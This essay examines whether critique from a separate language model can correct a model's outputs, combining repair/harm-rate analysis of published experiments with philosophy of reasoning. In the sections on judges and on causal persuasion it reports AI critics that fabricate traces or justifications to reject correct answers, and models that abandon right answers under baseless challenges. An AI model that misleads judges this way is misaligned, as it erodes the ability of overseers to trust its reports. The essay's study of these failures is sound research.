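# Can critique from a separate model correct a model's outputs?

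## What it means for a critic to correct a model's output

In AI critique, an AI model looks for faults in a model's answer so that a person or a model can act on what it finds. Most work on it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *critic* reads the *answering model*'s answer and writes a *critique*, which may be just a verdict, the location of an error, a reason or a suggested change. The answering model then usually reads the critique and writes a second version. The technique is already in commercial use. In April 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company, released an experimental reviewer called Rubber Duck for its command-line coding assistant. When one of Anthropic's Claude models does the programming, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticises its plans, code and tests.

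*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a successful correction. A model had written a web page that lists 12 files and lets the user filter them by size. Clearing the filters should have shown every file, but it showed none. The critic had the requirements and the source code but could not run the page. It traced the fault to the empty size boxes. The code converted their contents to numbers, which turned an empty box into the special value NaN ("not a number"). No file size counts as larger or smaller than NaN, so the filter removed all 12 files. The second version of the page checked for empty boxes first. A browser test then found all 12 files in the list and confirmed that the controls still reset correctly.

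Meng and colleagues also document cases where a step in this process failed. In one, the critic reported that a working message-selection feature was broken. In another, the critic correctly noticed that a page lacked a count of results on each tab but proposed a fix for an unrelated problem, so the counts were still missing after the model made the edit. Another critique identified the right fault and the right fix, but only one of the two revisions written from it included the fix. A further revision added a missing "liked" marker but broke the like counter. Whether a page works after revision therefore does not prove whether the critique was right.

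In all of these cases a single model wrote the pages, the critiques and the revisions, under different instructions. "Critic" more often means a separate model, as in GitHub's product. When a model criticises its own output with no outside information, the process is called *self-correction*, and its record is mixed. A critic also need not fix the problems it finds. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer reports its concerns but does not edit the files. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the roles to medicine, with the model as patient, the critic as doctor and the revision as treatment.

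### Four things that criticism can change

In the file filter case, criticism changed the text of an answer. Rubber Duck works the same way. In one of GitHub's tests, it found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, so a search page silently dropped three of its four filter categories. Criticism of this kind changes the model's work on one task but leaves the model itself unchanged for the next. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that step 3 contains an error and that the model should divide by 2 instead of 4.

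Criticism can also change which of several answers a system keeps, without changing the answers themselves. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a critic write several critiques of each of two candidate answers and kept the candidate that the critic labelled correct more often. This method picked the better answer in 64.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Selection cannot produce a right answer when every candidate is wrong.

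Sometimes the answer does not change, and the critique instead influences a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether to accept it. A bad critique can then lead the judge to reject a correct answer. In a case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model wrote a program that passed all ten tests. The critic traced the program by hand, left out one step in which a variable decreases, and reported that the output was wrong. When the answering model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A judge who does not run the program could easily believe the critic. Made-up traces like this accounted for 65–85% of the cases in which critics rejected correct code in that set of problems.

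The most lasting change is to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to everything. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a theorem-proving system that uses criticism in two ways. During training, a verifier model scores each proof and the score serves as a reward, which shifts the prover's weights towards proofs that score well and so affects every later answer. After training, the prover can receive a verifier's analysis as a list of issues to fix, which changes only the current proof.

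### How a critique reaches a language model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and picks one according to those probabilities. A critique adds to that text. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, the problem comes first, then the model's draft, then the critique where the user's next message would go, and the model continues from there. Its weights stay the same, but the probabilities of what it writes next now depend on the critique as well as the problem and the draft.

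In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how advice affects a model's answers and its confidence in them. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. Then they told it which answer another language model had given, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They measured Gemma's confidence from the scores it assigned to each option. When Gemma was shown its own first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it switched 39.2% of the time, and it switched more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

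The other model did not exist. The experimenters made up its answer and its accuracy figure, so a line of text was enough to change the probabilities. The line contained no argument about latitude, but it did give the source's track record, which is a kind of reason, and the model responded to it. The experiment did not test the harder question of whether models can tell a sound argument from an unsound one that sounds just as good.

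### Repair, harm and the break-even point

Criticism can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong answers that become right after criticism. The *harm rate*, h, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a model starts with accuracy A, then it keeps A(1 − h) of its right answers and gains (1 − A)r from its wrong ones:

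accuracy after revision = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)r − Ah. That is positive only when A is below r/(r + h).

Suppose critique leads a model to fix 40% of its wrong answers (r = 0.4) and abandon 10% of its right ones (h = 0.1). A model that gets 70 questions out of 100 right loses 7 of them and fixes 12 of the other 30, which brings it to 75. A model that starts at 90 loses 9 and fixes only 4, so it drops to 85, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer errors to fix. At these rates, critique raises accuracy only if the model starts below 80%.

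Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the higher a model's starting accuracy, the more the repair rate must exceed the harm rate for critique to help. The repair rate must be more than three times the harm rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than nineteen times at 95%. Since no critic can repair more than all of the errors, a critic that spoils over one in nineteen right answers cannot raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 95%. The formula only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds for any set of questions scored before and after critique. Reitich calls the two rates correction and corruption, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them recovery and harm, and *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) calls them beneficial and harmful revision.

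The effect appears in real data. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, revise its programs after criticism from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also trained their own critic, rewarding it when the revised program passed its tests. The two benchmarks were CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, and MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises. The repair and harm rates below follow from their published accuracies and counts of changed answers.

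| Benchmark and critic | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 7.9% | 5.3% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 10.7% |
| MBPP+, GPT-4o | 77.8% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| MBPP+, trained critic | 77.8% | 11.0% | 1.8% | 85.7% | 78.8% |

On the easy exercises, GPT-4o's criticism had three times the repair rate and about a fifth of the harm rate that it had on the hard problems. Yet accuracy rose on the hard problems and fell slightly on the easy ones. The trained critic did better than GPT-4o on the easy exercises, even though it repaired fewer errors, because it spoiled far fewer right answers. When a model is usually right, leaving its correct answers alone can matter more than finding its errors.

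*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant from round to round, in which case repeating the loop moves accuracy towards the break-even point, r/(r + h), and no further. With r at 0.4 and h at 0.1, that point is 80%. The model that started at 70% rises to 75%, then 77.5%, and continues towards 80%, while the one that started at 90% falls towards it. Constant rates are only an approximation. After five rounds with GPT-4o as critic, accuracy on MBPP+ had fallen to 74.6%, already below the 76.2% at which constant rates would have stopped the decline.

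A repair rate also needs a baseline, because a model that tries again may succeed without any help. *Seq@K* (2026) graded tasks against lists of criteria, gave each model several attempts and scored the best one. With no feedback, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 later met 37.2% of the criteria that its first attempt had failed. A critic that could not see the grading criteria lowered this to 26.0%, and one that could see them raised it to 77.1%. The other two models did better with the critic that could not see the criteria than with no feedback. With only thirty tasks per model, the smaller gaps may be noise, but the 37.2% baseline shows why a critique should not be credited with every repair that follows it.

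*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) divides the wrong answers that stay wrong after critique into those the model resubmits unchanged and those it changes to another wrong answer. Either could cause a low repair rate, but the remedies differ. A model that resubmits the same answer despite good criticism needs to be more responsive to it, whereas a model that changes its answer but is still wrong may need a more specific critique, or may be unable to solve the problem.

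### Better answers and the model's own revision

A critic might improve a model's outputs without the improvement being the model's own revision. A change is the model's own revision if the model made it because it recognised a good reason to. Repair and harm rates measure whether outputs improve for a given model, critic and set of tasks, but they don't show whether the model changed its answers for that reason.

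Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions, which are not critiques but also reach the model as added text. On 500 arithmetic problems, a Mistral model working alone got 34.6% right. After it received solutions from Llama 3.2, which scored 83.8% on its own, Mistral got 85.2% right, including 263 of the 327 problems it had missed. Mistral may have used the solutions to find its mistakes, or it may have copied the final answers, and its accuracy would look much the same either way. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, which suggests that it was not checking them very well.

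People disagree about both questions, and four positions are relevant here. Some philosophers hold that genuine revision has to come from the reasoner's own judgement, so a critic can offer reasons but cannot do the revising. Other writers hold that outside criticism is only one of many causes acting on a reasoner, and that a bad argument may influence it as much as a good one. A more practical position is that a separate critic supplies what the answering model lacks, such as knowledge or the ability to spot an error it keeps missing in its own work. Finally, advocates of *debate* and *recursive critique* believe that a well-designed contest can make the true answer easier to argue for than a false one. In debate, two models argue before a judge, and in recursive critique, critiques are themselves criticised until a judge can decide.

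## The view that revision must come from the reasoner's own judgement

On the view that revision must come from the reasoner's own judgement, a reasoner revises an answer only if it sees a reason to change it. Suppose a pupil gets a sum wrong, and a teacher writes the right answer and the working in the margin. The pupil might copy the answer, or might follow the working, see the mistake and change the answer for that reason. Only the second counts as revision on this view, even though the pupil writes the same answer in both cases.

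This view could lead to a strong or a weak conclusion about critics. The strong one is that critics cannot correct anyone, because nobody can revise another person's judgement. The weak one is that critics can correct people, but only through those people's own assessment of the criticism. The main arguments come from work on freedom, self-knowledge and inference. They concern human reasoners, so working out which conclusion they support takes some care.

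### Kant on direction from outside

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the view in the third part of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), while arguing that rational beings must regard themselves as free. He claims that we cannot conceive of reason knowingly letting something outside it direct its judgements, because people who thought of their own judgement that way would be attributing it to an impulse rather than to their reason.

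Suppose a woman learns that she believes a bridge is safe only because a hypnotist planted the belief. She can still report the belief, but she can no longer treat it as her own judgement about the bridge, which would require looking at the evidence. *Kant and the Significance of Self-Consciousness* (Boyle, 2005) connects rationality with self-consciousness in a similar way, starting from Kant's remark that "I think" must be able to accompany a person's representations.

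Kant's claim covers only what reasoners can do knowingly, so it allows that a hypnotist might succeed without the woman noticing. "Outside" here means outside reason, not outside the person. If an engineer shows the woman the load calculations and she follows them, her new belief came from someone else, but she has no grounds to attribute it to an impulse. A critic who gives reasons is more like the engineer than the hypnotist.

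### Burge on reviewing one's own beliefs

The American philosopher Tyler Burge made a more detailed argument in "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996). Sorgiovanni reconstructs and defends it in *The Agential Point of View* (2019). The argument starts from what Burge calls critical reasoning, in which people think about their reasons as reasons and assess how good they are. Burge distinguishes the *reviewing perspective*, from which someone checks their beliefs, from the *reviewed perspective*, which contains those beliefs.

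Suppose a juror believes that the defendant is guilty, then rechecks the evidence and realises that this belief rests entirely on one witness, who could not have seen the street. According to Burge, this realisation normally gives the juror an immediate reason to drop the belief or look for better grounds, with no extra premise needed. The reason applies both from the perspective of the review and from that of the belief under review, because both perspectives belong to the same point of view.

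Suppose a journalist covering the trial reasonably concludes that the juror's belief rests on that witness alone. The juror may also have relied on phone records that the journalist doesn't know about. If so, the juror's belief is reasonable too. The journalist's conclusion bears on what the juror should believe only if it is correct. Even then, nothing has changed for the juror, who may never hear of it.

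Burge argues against the theory that people know their own minds only by observation, as they know other people's minds. If that theory were true, the juror would know their own beliefs only as the journalist does, and could always be reasonably mistaken about them. Finding a fault in those beliefs would then never give the juror an immediate reason to change them. Since people do reason critically, Burge concludes that they must know at least some of their own attitudes in another way.

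The journalist seems to reason critically about the juror without this immediate link, so why should critical reasoning need it? Sorgiovanni answers that the link comes from a norm that covers only one's own case: if you reasonably judge that it is reasonable for you to believe something, then you ought to believe it. The norm does not extend to other people, so my reasonable judgement about what Jones should believe does not settle what Jones ought to believe. This is the part of Burge's argument that bears most directly on critics, because it means that even when a critic's verdict is excellent, the reasoner must still make its own judgement.

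People who assess someone else's reasoning rely on commitments of their own, and Burge says they are not critical reasoners unless they are inclined to check those commitments too. The critic that traced a correct program wrongly, then repeated its trace after the answering model pointed out the missing step, did not meet that standard.

Burge's contrast between juror and journalist is weaker for written work. It depends largely on the risk of misreading someone's mind, and that risk is small when a critic reads a proof, because the critic doesn't have to guess what its author believes. If the third line divides by 4 where it should divide by 2, the line is wrong whatever the author had in mind. But the author still has to learn of the error, and accept that it is one, before having a reason to rewrite the line.

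In *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Larkin objects that Burge's theory would entitle us to beliefs about the world without observation, which Larkin considers absurd. Burge says that we are entitled to judgements about our own minds because critical reasoning needs them, and that these judgements can't be wrong as long as we are thinking properly. Suppose a woman's critical reasoning uses the judgement that she believes there is a table in front of her. That judgement has to be true, so she must have the belief about the table. Her reasoning therefore needs that belief too, and by Burge's principle she is entitled to it for that reason alone, without looking at the table. Burge could avoid this result by giving up the principle that whatever critical reasoning needs is warranted. He could still distinguish reviewing one's own beliefs from reviewing someone else's, because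 that distinction does not depend on the principle.

### Doubts about immediacy

Burge says that reflection gives us some rational control over our reasoning. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd questions this in *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*. He replies that people can feel in control without being in control, and that they often reason badly about politics while feeling in charge of their thoughts. He also argues that reflection helps only in some domains or for some people, so it is not generally more rational than unreflective thinking. Byrd doubts, too, that anything in the brain could be immediate, since every neural process is open to influence from others.

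Byrd's point about the brain does not seem to count against Burge's claim, because by "immediate" Burge means that someone who finds the fault needs no further premise to have a reason to change. Similarly, a chess move that leaves the king in check is illegal as soon as the player makes it, even if both players need a minute, and a great deal of neural processing, to notice. The other two doubts are more serious. They don't challenge the claim that the juror has a reason to change, but they make it uncertain how often people act on such reasons and whether their beliefs improve when they do.

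The philosopher Brie Gertler describes a juror who sees that the evidence is weak but goes on believing that the defendant is guilty, and who can get rid of the belief only by repeatedly picturing the defendant's alibi. For Burge, needing such an exercise shows that the juror is not reasoning critically. Gertler contrasts this juror with another whose belief disappears as soon as the weakness of the evidence becomes clear. She argues that critical reasoning depends on how a person's reasons affect a belief, not on how the person came to know about the belief. Sorgiovanni replies that a direct effect is not enough, because a juror who knew the belief only by observation might be wrong about having it, and so might have no real reason to change anything.

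If Gertler is right, outside criticism seems more like self-criticism. A juror who learns from the journalist that the witness could not have seen the street might lose the belief just as directly as one who worked this out alone. Gertler's stubborn juror also shows that self-criticism does not guarantee revision.

### Moran on making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of being active towards your own mind. One is to produce a belief or desire in yourself, using drugs, training or the help of friends. Moran thinks that you remain passive towards an attitude produced like this because you have inflicted it on yourself, just as a pain you cause by pinching yourself is still something that happens to you.

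Making up your mind is different from installing a desire in yourself. Moran imagines someone who concludes that they really want to put off a trip to Isfahan until they can stay for longer than a week. They considered what would be worth doing, and the desire expresses their answer. If their reasons no longer held, they would expect the desire to go too. If they found some technique for keeping it anyway, Moran would call that a sign of alienation from it.

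The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that people change their own minds the same way they change other people's, using methods that include arguments, threats and bribes. Moran disagrees, arguing that someone trying to change another person's belief can offer reasons they don't accept themselves, or use flattery or intimidation, because they care about what will work on that person. People deliberating for themselves cannot treat their own reasons that way, because they have to ask which considerations are good ones.

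Moran also argues that in ordinary argument, we assume the other person can see the point of a criticism and judge whether it gives them a reason to change their mind. Without that assumption, Moran says, there would be no point in criticising their reasoning, and both parties would have to wait and see what effect the words had. Moran cites Philippa Foot's remark that reasons are not like medicine that you take in the hope that it will work. In their work on language models, Pan, Saxon and colleagues compare the critic to a doctor and the revision to a treatment. Foot and Moran deny that a person relates to a good argument in this way.

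None of this supports the strong conclusion. Moran is explaining what must be true for criticism to make sense, which would be odd if criticism never corrected anyone. He also doesn't think we choose our beliefs at will, and he allows that in some psychological conditions a person's claim to have made up their mind is hollow. A sceptic could still reply that we assume too much about each other when we argue, and that reasons are just a kind of cause.

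### Why one more premise is never enough

A short dialogue from the 1890s puts the case for the reasoner's own part in a form that doesn't depend on any theory of self-knowledge. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two characters discuss a small piece of geometry:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
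- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks him to write this in his notebook as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He writes that down as D, and the Tortoise accepts it too. Achilles protests that logic will now take the Tortoise "by the throat", and the Tortoise has him write down E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some time later, the notebook is nearly full and Achilles and the Tortoise have passed a thousand steps.

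The same could happen with a critique. Take the web page whose size filter hid all 12 files. The critic could tell the programmer that (A) the code turns an empty size box into NaN, and (B) the filter drops any file whose size it compares with NaN. It follows that (Z) the filter removes every file when the boxes are empty. A programmer like the Tortoise could accept A and B and leave the code alone. The critic could add C, "if A and B are true, the filter removes every file", and the programmer could accept that too and still not change the code.

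A second critic doesn't help with this problem. If the second critic writes that the first critique is sound, the programmer has one more statement to accept. If the second critic disputes B, the programmer has to decide between the two critics, and a third critic's opinion would be another statement. However many statements are added, the programmer still has to draw a conclusion from the ones they accept.

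But the regress arises no matter where the premises come from. A programmer who discovered A and B without help would still have to draw the conclusion. So Carroll's dialogue doesn't show that outside critics are less effective than the programmer's own second thoughts. It is also compatible with critics being very useful, because most programmers are not like the Tortoise. The one who wrote the filter may never have noticed A, and may see the rest as soon as somebody points it out.

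### What the Tortoise lacks

Eric Marcus, in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, says that the Tortoise, or the reasoner it pretends to be, never puts its pieces of information together. Marcus also considers giving the Tortoise a mechanism that would make it believe Z once its list reached a certain length. The belief would then be something that happened to the Tortoise, and it would still not have inferred anything.

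In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposes a further requirement for inference, which he calls the *taking condition*. He gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. The condition requires that this person take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, bases his defence of this condition on the example of a gloomy character in the style of Woody Allen. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man has not inferred it, since he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of suffering. Boghossian wants an account of inference on which, unlike in mere association,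 the premises become the person's basis for the conclusion, so that we can call the reasoning good or bad and hold the person responsible for it.

The taking condition may seem to restart Carroll's regress. If people had to infer that the premises support the conclusion, they would also have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases people don't infer this. They have an intellectual impression that whenever such premises hold, the conclusion must hold too. A second regress could arise if people needed a further inference to get from the taking to the conclusion. Boghossian compares this step to the way a tennis player acts on an intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention guides the stroke without any reasoning in between.

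Boghossian says that people cannot get their most basic takings from testimony. A teacher can tell a pupil that two premises support a conclusion, and the pupil may believe it, but in the simplest cases the pupil has to see for themselves that they do. This is the view's clearest limit on what a critic can provide, but it applies only to the most basic steps. For a long proof, a pupil can rely on the teacher's word that the theorem follows and use basic steps of their own to reason from it.

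Several philosophers think Boghossian's taking condition is too demanding. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Susanna Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, describes someone who finds that a light won't go on and at once thinks they probably pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. The conclusion simply occurs to them, but they are responsible for it because they can then keep it, check it or reject it.

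If these critics of Boghossian are right, a programmer could read a sound critique, find the fix obvious and make it without ever thinking that the premises support the conclusion. The revision would still be the programmer's own in Richard's sense, because they could still check it. Marcus similarly argues that when people clearly understand the premises and see what follows, they believe the conclusion in believing the premises, without a separate act. His example is a father who finds money missing from his wallet and realises, though he would like to think otherwise, that his son is stealing again. So accepting a criticism need not involve a moment of consent after understanding it.

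However, a reasoner can also understand an argument without accepting its conclusion. Wright (2012) suggests distinguishing inference in general from coming to a conclusion in particular. The programmer might work out that B follows from the critic's premises, then reject B after looking at the code.

All of this concerns people, and Boghossian explicitly excludes machines from inference in the relevant sense because we do not hold them responsible for their reasoning. The exclusion applies equally to a language model that criticises its own answer and to one that reads another model's critique, so it does not support having models correct themselves instead of relying on separate critics. Boghossian grants that a looser notion, a transition between representations that is sensitive to their content, may account for what people call inference in machines. Experimenters can test whether a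 model meets this lower standard by changing the content of a critique.

### Taking someone's word for it

People often change their minds because of criticism without seeing what was wrong. A pupil whose teacher says that line 3 contains a mistake may cross out the answer before finding the mistake. If using one's own judgement required working through every reason, then on this view the pupil's change would not count as revision, and neither would much ordinary learning.

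The *Acceptance Principle*, which Burge defends in "Content Preservation" (1993), covers this case. As Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding*, it entitles people to accept as true what others present to them as true and intelligible, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Hearers ordinarily just believe what they hear. They don't use the principle as a premise; philosophers state it to explain why believing is reasonable. Since accepting someone's word is not an inference on this account, Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

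Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane. You have no special evidence for or against her trustworthiness. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have let you believe her, while David Hume would have wanted independent grounds first. Tyler Burge sides with Reid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge*, he argues that speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

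Together with Burge's argument about self-review, this means that outside criticism can become part of a person's own reasoning. When the teacher says that line 3 is wrong, the pupil is entitled to believe it, and so reasonably believes that the answer rests on a mistake. By the self-review argument, the pupil then has an immediate reason to drop the answer or look for new grounds. The pupil who does so is responding to a reason, even though the information came from the teacher and the pupil has not yet understood the mistake.

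The pupil already had a view about line 3, whereas the person who hears about Spokane usually has no opinion on where the stranger grew up. Someone who receives a criticism normally believes what is being criticised, so the exception for stronger reasons may apply, and the Acceptance Principle includes no rule for weighing one's own working against a critic's word. Burge's entitlement is also compatible with error. A pupil who trusts a normally reliable teacher's mistaken correction can quite reasonably replace a right answer with a wrong one, so revising for a reason doesn't prevent harm.

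Burge later withdrew part of the theory. He had held that some beliefs based on other people's word need no support from experience, but he came to think that hearing or reading the words always adds at least a little empirical support. This change doesn't affect whether the pupil is reasonable. Graham's objection matters more for AI critics. He grants the Acceptance Principle but argues that Burge has not shown that it rests on the nature of reason. What people tell each other may be reliable only because of contingent facts about human social life. If so, the principle that we may normally trust a stranger about her home town would not show that we, or an answering model, may trust a language model's critique. The critic's track record would have to support that trust.

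### Which conclusion the arguments support

Even if a reasoner must accept a critique before revising, it doesn't follow that critics can't correct the reasoner. Someone who believes that the oven is hot has to treat a low thermometer reading as evidence before changing their mind, but we still say that thermometers can correct beliefs. Similarly, notes that a person made last week can correct them only if they read the notes and accept the content. If the need for acceptance ruled out correction by critics, it would also rule out most of what people call correcting themselves.

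The arguments do support the weak conclusion, provided that "assessment" includes judging a source as well as following an argument. A pupil can assess a criticism by working through line 3, or by having decent reasons to trust the teacher and being ready to stop if those reasons fail. The weak conclusion excludes changes that would have happened regardless of the merits of the criticism or its source, as with the hypnotist.

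By this standard, copying can sometimes be a reasonable revision. The Mistral model that gained so much from a stronger model's solutions might have been right to copy them if it had some sign that they were better. The stronger model's losses after it saw Mistral's solutions are harder to defend this way. Gemma 3 came closer to the standard when it deferred more often to advisers with a higher stated accuracy, as someone assessing a source should.

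## The view that criticism works only as a cause

Some philosophers want revision to come from a reasoner's own judgement, in which the reasoner considers a criticism and then decides whether to accept it. Other writers object that considering and deciding are physical events that the criticism helps to cause. On their view, a critique changes an answer in the same general way that a cup of coffee might, by acting on a system that happens to react to it.

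### Minds that no argument can move

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in two essays from 2008. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he claims that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, there is a possible mind that would not accept it. One of his reasons is that even if we count only the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits, a statement about all of them has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false.

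Yudkowsky also describes how to build a mind that rejects an argument another mind accepts. Suppose a machine accepts an argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical machine in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and switches the output to −3 volts. This machine rejects the argument without breaking any law of physics. Anyone who thinks that a good enough argument must convince every mind has to explain what would stop the grey man. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves.

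*Created Already In Motion* applies this idea to Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion. According to Yudkowsky, the Tortoise lacks a *dynamic*, a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include both X and "if X then Y". A rock lacks this dynamic too, and no argument can give it one. Below the essay, a reader objects that the Tortoise would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, and so on forever. But a dynamic is a process in a mind, not a statement the mind stores, so it can run without a further instruction.

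Minds that do respond to evidence may still respond differently to the same evidence. Yudkowsky imagines two reasoners who follow Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. Because they started with different beliefs about the barrel, one puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7. Two models could likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same critique because they had different training.

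A language model seems to be the clearest example of criticism working only as a cause, because a critique can act on it only by altering its computation. It has no obvious place for the inner self that people are tempted to imagine in a person, one that is separate from the brain and approves or rejects what the brain proposes. Yudkowsky uses the old phrase "ghost in the machine" for this idea.

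Even a model's ability to detect errors is part of its computation, and researchers can adjust it. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes still gave the right final answer without mentioning a mistake. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with these recoveries, and by steering the models with it, they could control how well the models detected errors.

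None of this favours self-correction over a separate critic. Yudkowsky considers an AI that reviews its own code and may hand it back to its programmers, and points out that the mind doing the reviewing is still the one the programmers created. A model's criticism of its own answer affects the revision through the same kind of computation as another model's criticism would.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

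Someone who says that criticism is "only causal persuasion" could mean any of these:

- Every change of mind has a cause.
- Criticism has the same effect whether or not it gives a good reason.
- If something caused a change of mind, the reasoner did not make the change for a reason.

Yudkowsky's essays support the claim that every change of mind has a cause, and this is hardly in doubt for language models. The other two claims don't follow from it.

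A pocket calculator works entirely through electrical events, yet it displays 56 for 7 × 8 because engineers arranged its circuits to follow the arithmetic. Training could similarly produce a mind that is usually persuaded by sound criticism and not by unsound criticism. Yudkowsky does not deny this; he says only that an argument's validity cannot consist in its power to convince every possible mind.

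Another reader of *Created Already In Motion* objects that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you are starting in the right place. That is a fair point, and it means that the effect of good and bad reasons depends on the particular mind. Some models can be swayed by bad reasons. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a critic rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17, with an invented justification, and the answering model changed its answer to 7. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), one kind of casual challenge persuaded models 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full rebuttal. So a critique can change a model's answer without giving a good reason, but these results don't show how much difference a good reason makes when everything else stays the same.

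### Causes that are also reasons

The claim that a cause rules out a reason is older than language models. Philosophy Now's *Reason as a Universal Constant* explains a distinction that the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis made between two uses of "because". We can say that an old man is ill because of something he ate, which gives a cause, or that he must be ill because he is late getting up, which gives our grounds for thinking so. A conclusion that doesn't follow from any grounds could be true only by chance. On this argument, a conclusion's validity depends on logic and not on physical causes, including earlier states of the thinker's own brain.

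The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis in 1948. According to Lewisiana, a website about Lewis, she objected that he had failed to separate irrational causes from merely non-rational ones. Learning that a belief came from wishful thinking gives us grounds to doubt it, because wishful thinking often produces unreasonable beliefs, but learning only that nerve cells fired does not. The multiplications inside a language model also seem to be merely non-rational, so they alone don't give us grounds to doubt its output.

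Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, went further and argued that acting for a reason requires that the reason cause the action. His paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), starts from the fact that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise only to please his doctor. Davidson argues that the man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight only if that desire and belief caused him to exercise. He thinks that philosophers who reject this answer leave the word "because" unexplained.

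Davidson was writing about actions, but his argument also applies to criticism. Suppose a programmer reads a sound critique of her code and also hears that her manager wants the change. If she then makes the change, she does so for the critic's reason only if that reason helped cause her to make it. People who think that genuine revision must happen for a reason therefore need criticism to work as a cause.

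Davidson also responds to the worry that if our actions have causes, we are helpless victims of whatever happens inside us. He suggests that people who worry about this assume another agent is behind every cause. Many causes have no agent behind them, including a person's own beliefs and desires, which are what make some actions free and intentional.

Davidson's theory allows one event to have several true descriptions. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, though there is no law of nature about newspaper pages. Similarly, a critique can be both a string of numbers that altered a computation and a good reason to check for empty size boxes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning the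 earlier consensus that reasons could not be causes, and many people now regard his view as obviously true.

### The right cause by the wrong route

Causation is not enough, however, as Davidson came to accept. In a 1973 essay he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and also caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the reason for it.

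The same thing can happen with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief "I see Sylvia" helped cause the belief "my leg hurts" but is not evidence for it.

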